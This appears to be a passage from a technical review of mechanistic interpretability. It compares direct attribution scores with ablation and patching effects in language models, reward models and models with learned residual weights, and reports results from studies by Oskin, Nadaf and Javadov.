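Rescaling can also distort an ablation measured on a single logit. Suppose the two leading tokens have logits of −78 and −80, and removing some components shortens the stream by 4%. The logits become −81.25 and −83.33. The leading token's logit drops by more than 3, even though its lead grows from 2 to 2.08.

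Oskin compared the two measures at different numbers of removed components. In GPT-2, where the predicted token's logit was about −78, they typically gave opposite directions for the effect in 39% of cases. The figure was 30% in OLMo-2 1B and 3% in his own model. He therefore usually measures damage by the predicted token's lead over its strongest rival. A shift common to all the logits does not change this lead, but the lead still grows or shrinks with the scale.

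### How few components does a prediction need?

Many of the best-known results on component scores come from tasks chosen for their simplicity, such as copying a name. Oskin instead looked at ordinary next-token predictions in eighteen models. He trained six himself, all about the size of GPT-2 small but with different MLP designs. The other twelve are public models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Mistral.

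Oskin's components are smaller than heads or blocks. Each is one MLP neuron or one attention channel. An attention channel is one of the numbers that a head gathers from other tokens, multiplied by a fixed output vector. With 64 channels per head, a model with GPT-2 small's design has 46,080 components. Oskin considered only predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 30%.

He sorted the components by their direct score for the predicted token, then added the scores from the highest down until their sum reached 90% of the net total over all components. This took a median of 53 components in the baseline, the main model he trained, and between 31 and 330 in the public models. When he ignored the signs and required 90% of the absolute total, the baseline needed 23,971 components.

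The choice of total matters so much because most of what the components write cancels out. In the baseline, the negative scores add up to about 20 times the net total, so the positive scores add up to about 21 times the net. The top 53 components reach 90% of the net, which is only $0.9/21$, or about 4%, of the sum of the positive scores.

A small count can therefore arise even when the writes are not concentrated in a few components. Suppose 110 components write +1 each and 100 write −1 each. The net is 10, so any nine of the positive writers reach 90% of it, although all the writes are the same size. The real scores are less even, since 53 components are only 0.1% of the baseline. But two further tests give better evidence that a few components matter.

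Oskin first zeroed the outputs of the highest-scoring components at the position being predicted, looking for the smallest number that changed the top token. He then looked for a small set that could produce the token without the rest. To test a set, he zeroed every other neuron and channel at that position and let the kept components recompute their outputs.

| Model | To reach 90% of net | To reach 90% of absolute total | Removed to change the token | Enough to produce it |
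|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 53 | 23,971 | 13 | 8 |
| GPT-2 | 81 | 21,390 | 12 | 6 |
| OPT 125M | 31 | 3,291 | 6 | 16 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 208 | 66,695 | 22 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 162 | 122,212 | 14 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 330 | 194,783 | 34 | 2 |

Each entry is a median over the predictions for which the quantity exists. In the baseline, the token stayed the same on 27% of predictions no matter how many top-scoring components were removed. Direct scores still identify components that matter, because removing the same number of random components rarely changed the token.

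They are much worse at finding a set of components that can reproduce the token on its own. In the baseline, the eight highest-scoring components did so on only 7% of predictions. Oskin's search did better by adding back the components that supply the kept ones with their inputs. Random sets of the same size never reproduced the token in any model.

The test in the last column is easier to pass than it may seem. The token only has to rank first, and zeroing everything else also removes the writes that support competing tokens, so the model may be much less confident than it was. All the other positions compute normally, so a single attention channel can bring in the result of a long calculation at an earlier token. Tracing inputs back through the network links a typical baseline prediction to 736 components, or 1.6% of the model, and predictions in the public models to between 1% and 3%.

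The search also failed on many predictions, including 90 of 150 in Llama-3.2 1B, and it required the right token to be known in advance. The sets it finds are not unique either. Starting from a random set instead of from high-scoring components led to a different final set, with an average overlap of 0.31 between the two (shared components divided by all components in either set). A fifth of the pairs shared no components.

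Even with these limits, the tests suggest that a small number of neurons and channels can determine many ordinary predictions, but not that one layer usually does. In the models Oskin trained, the smallest such sets typically span about five layers. Between 79% and 100% of the components in a model's sets appear for only one prediction, so averaging scores over unrelated prompts would hide most of them.

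### Reward models

A reward model scores a reply to a prompt, and developers use the score to train chat models. Its final step is simpler than a language model's, with one output direction instead of one per vocabulary token. If $w_r$ is that direction, the score is $w_r \cdot h_L$ plus a constant, and at a frozen scale it splits exactly into one term per write.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared these terms with patching effects in two 32-layer models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B. For one pair of replies in each of three categories, he ran the model on the preferred reply and replaced each block's writes with those from the rejected reply, one block at a time. He then ranked the 64 attention and MLP blocks twice, by the size of their direct contribution and by the size of their patching effect. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean that they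 agree perfectly.

| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLP blocks had the largest direct contributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91. The largest patching effects came from the first two MLP blocks, at 30.31 and 11.53, and the first attention block, at 6.09. The late MLP blocks had almost no patching effect.

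Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, since other paths can make up for a late MLP block but nothing downstream can recover from damage to an early layer. Redundancy can't fully explain it, because no block follows the last MLP to compensate for it. Apart from rescaling, swapping the last MLP's write at the final token must change the score by exactly the difference between its contributions to the two replies. A block that adds nearly the same large amount to both scores can therefore have almost no patching effect. Comparing patching effects with the difference in each block's contributions, instead of with the contributions themselves, would test this.

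The two measurements also cover different tokens, since the direct contribution uses only the write at the final token and the patch replaces a block's writes at every token. Patching an early block puts information about the words of one reply into a run on another. The 30.31 effect is almost five times the average score gap of 6.4 between preferred and rejected helpfulness replies, so the patch may have disrupted the model instead of transferring a preference.

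The decomposition isn't exact for ArmoRM either, because the model combines 19 objectives with weights that depend on the prompt, while Nadaf's library uses the plain average of their directions by default. These problems, and the use of one pair per category, make the correlations weak evidence that direct attribution and patching generally disagree in reward models.

Scores from a single run can predict ablation effects when they measure the same route that the ablation cuts. Chen and colleagues scored how strongly each component feeds later attention or MLP blocks in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They removed each component's write from those blocks' inputs and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Within layers, the rank correlation between score and damage was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLP blocks.

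### Learned weights in place of simple addition

Block attention residuals use learned weights where an ordinary transformer gives every write a weight of 1. The model stores a summary of each completed group of layers, and before each attention or MLP block, it forms a weighted average of these summaries and the current group's state. The weights add up to 1 and depend on the input, but they may not show which earlier layers matter.

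Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested this on a 28-layer, 600-million-parameter model that had learned such weights from the start of training. The task was to look up a value in a short list and choose it from four options. Javadov set the weight on one kind of source to zero, scaled up the others so that they summed to 1, and measured the drop in the log-probability of the right answer.

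| Source | Weight, attention | Drop, attention | Weight, MLP | Drop, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.130 | 0.228 | 6.382 |
| Latest completed group | 0.099 | 0.016 | 0.085 | 0.064 |
| Older groups | 0.368 | 1.885 | 0.083 | −0.193 |
| Current group | 0.338 | 2.444 | 0.603 | 1.254 |

The weights are averaged over correctly solved examples at the final token. For MLP blocks, the embedding has less than half the weight of the current group but five times the effect. For attention, the latest completed group has a weight of almost 0.1 but no detectable effect.

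Sorting the sources by weight and by effect gives the same order apart from the top two, for both attention and MLP blocks, so the evidence doesn't fully support the sharp dissociation between weight and importance that Javadov describes. The weights are a much less reliable guide to the size of an effect than to its rank, because a weight leaves out the length and direction of the vector it multiplies, and an average over all layers can hide a source that matters in only a few. For example, almost the entire effect of the embedding on MLP blocks comes from the first third of the network, where few other sources can take its place.

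The weights can also be uninformative. Javadov loaded an ordinary transformer into the same software with a fixed rule that gave the current group most of the weight, 0.840 on average. The software output weights for every layer, but they depended only on the number of available sources and were the same for every prompt in the task.
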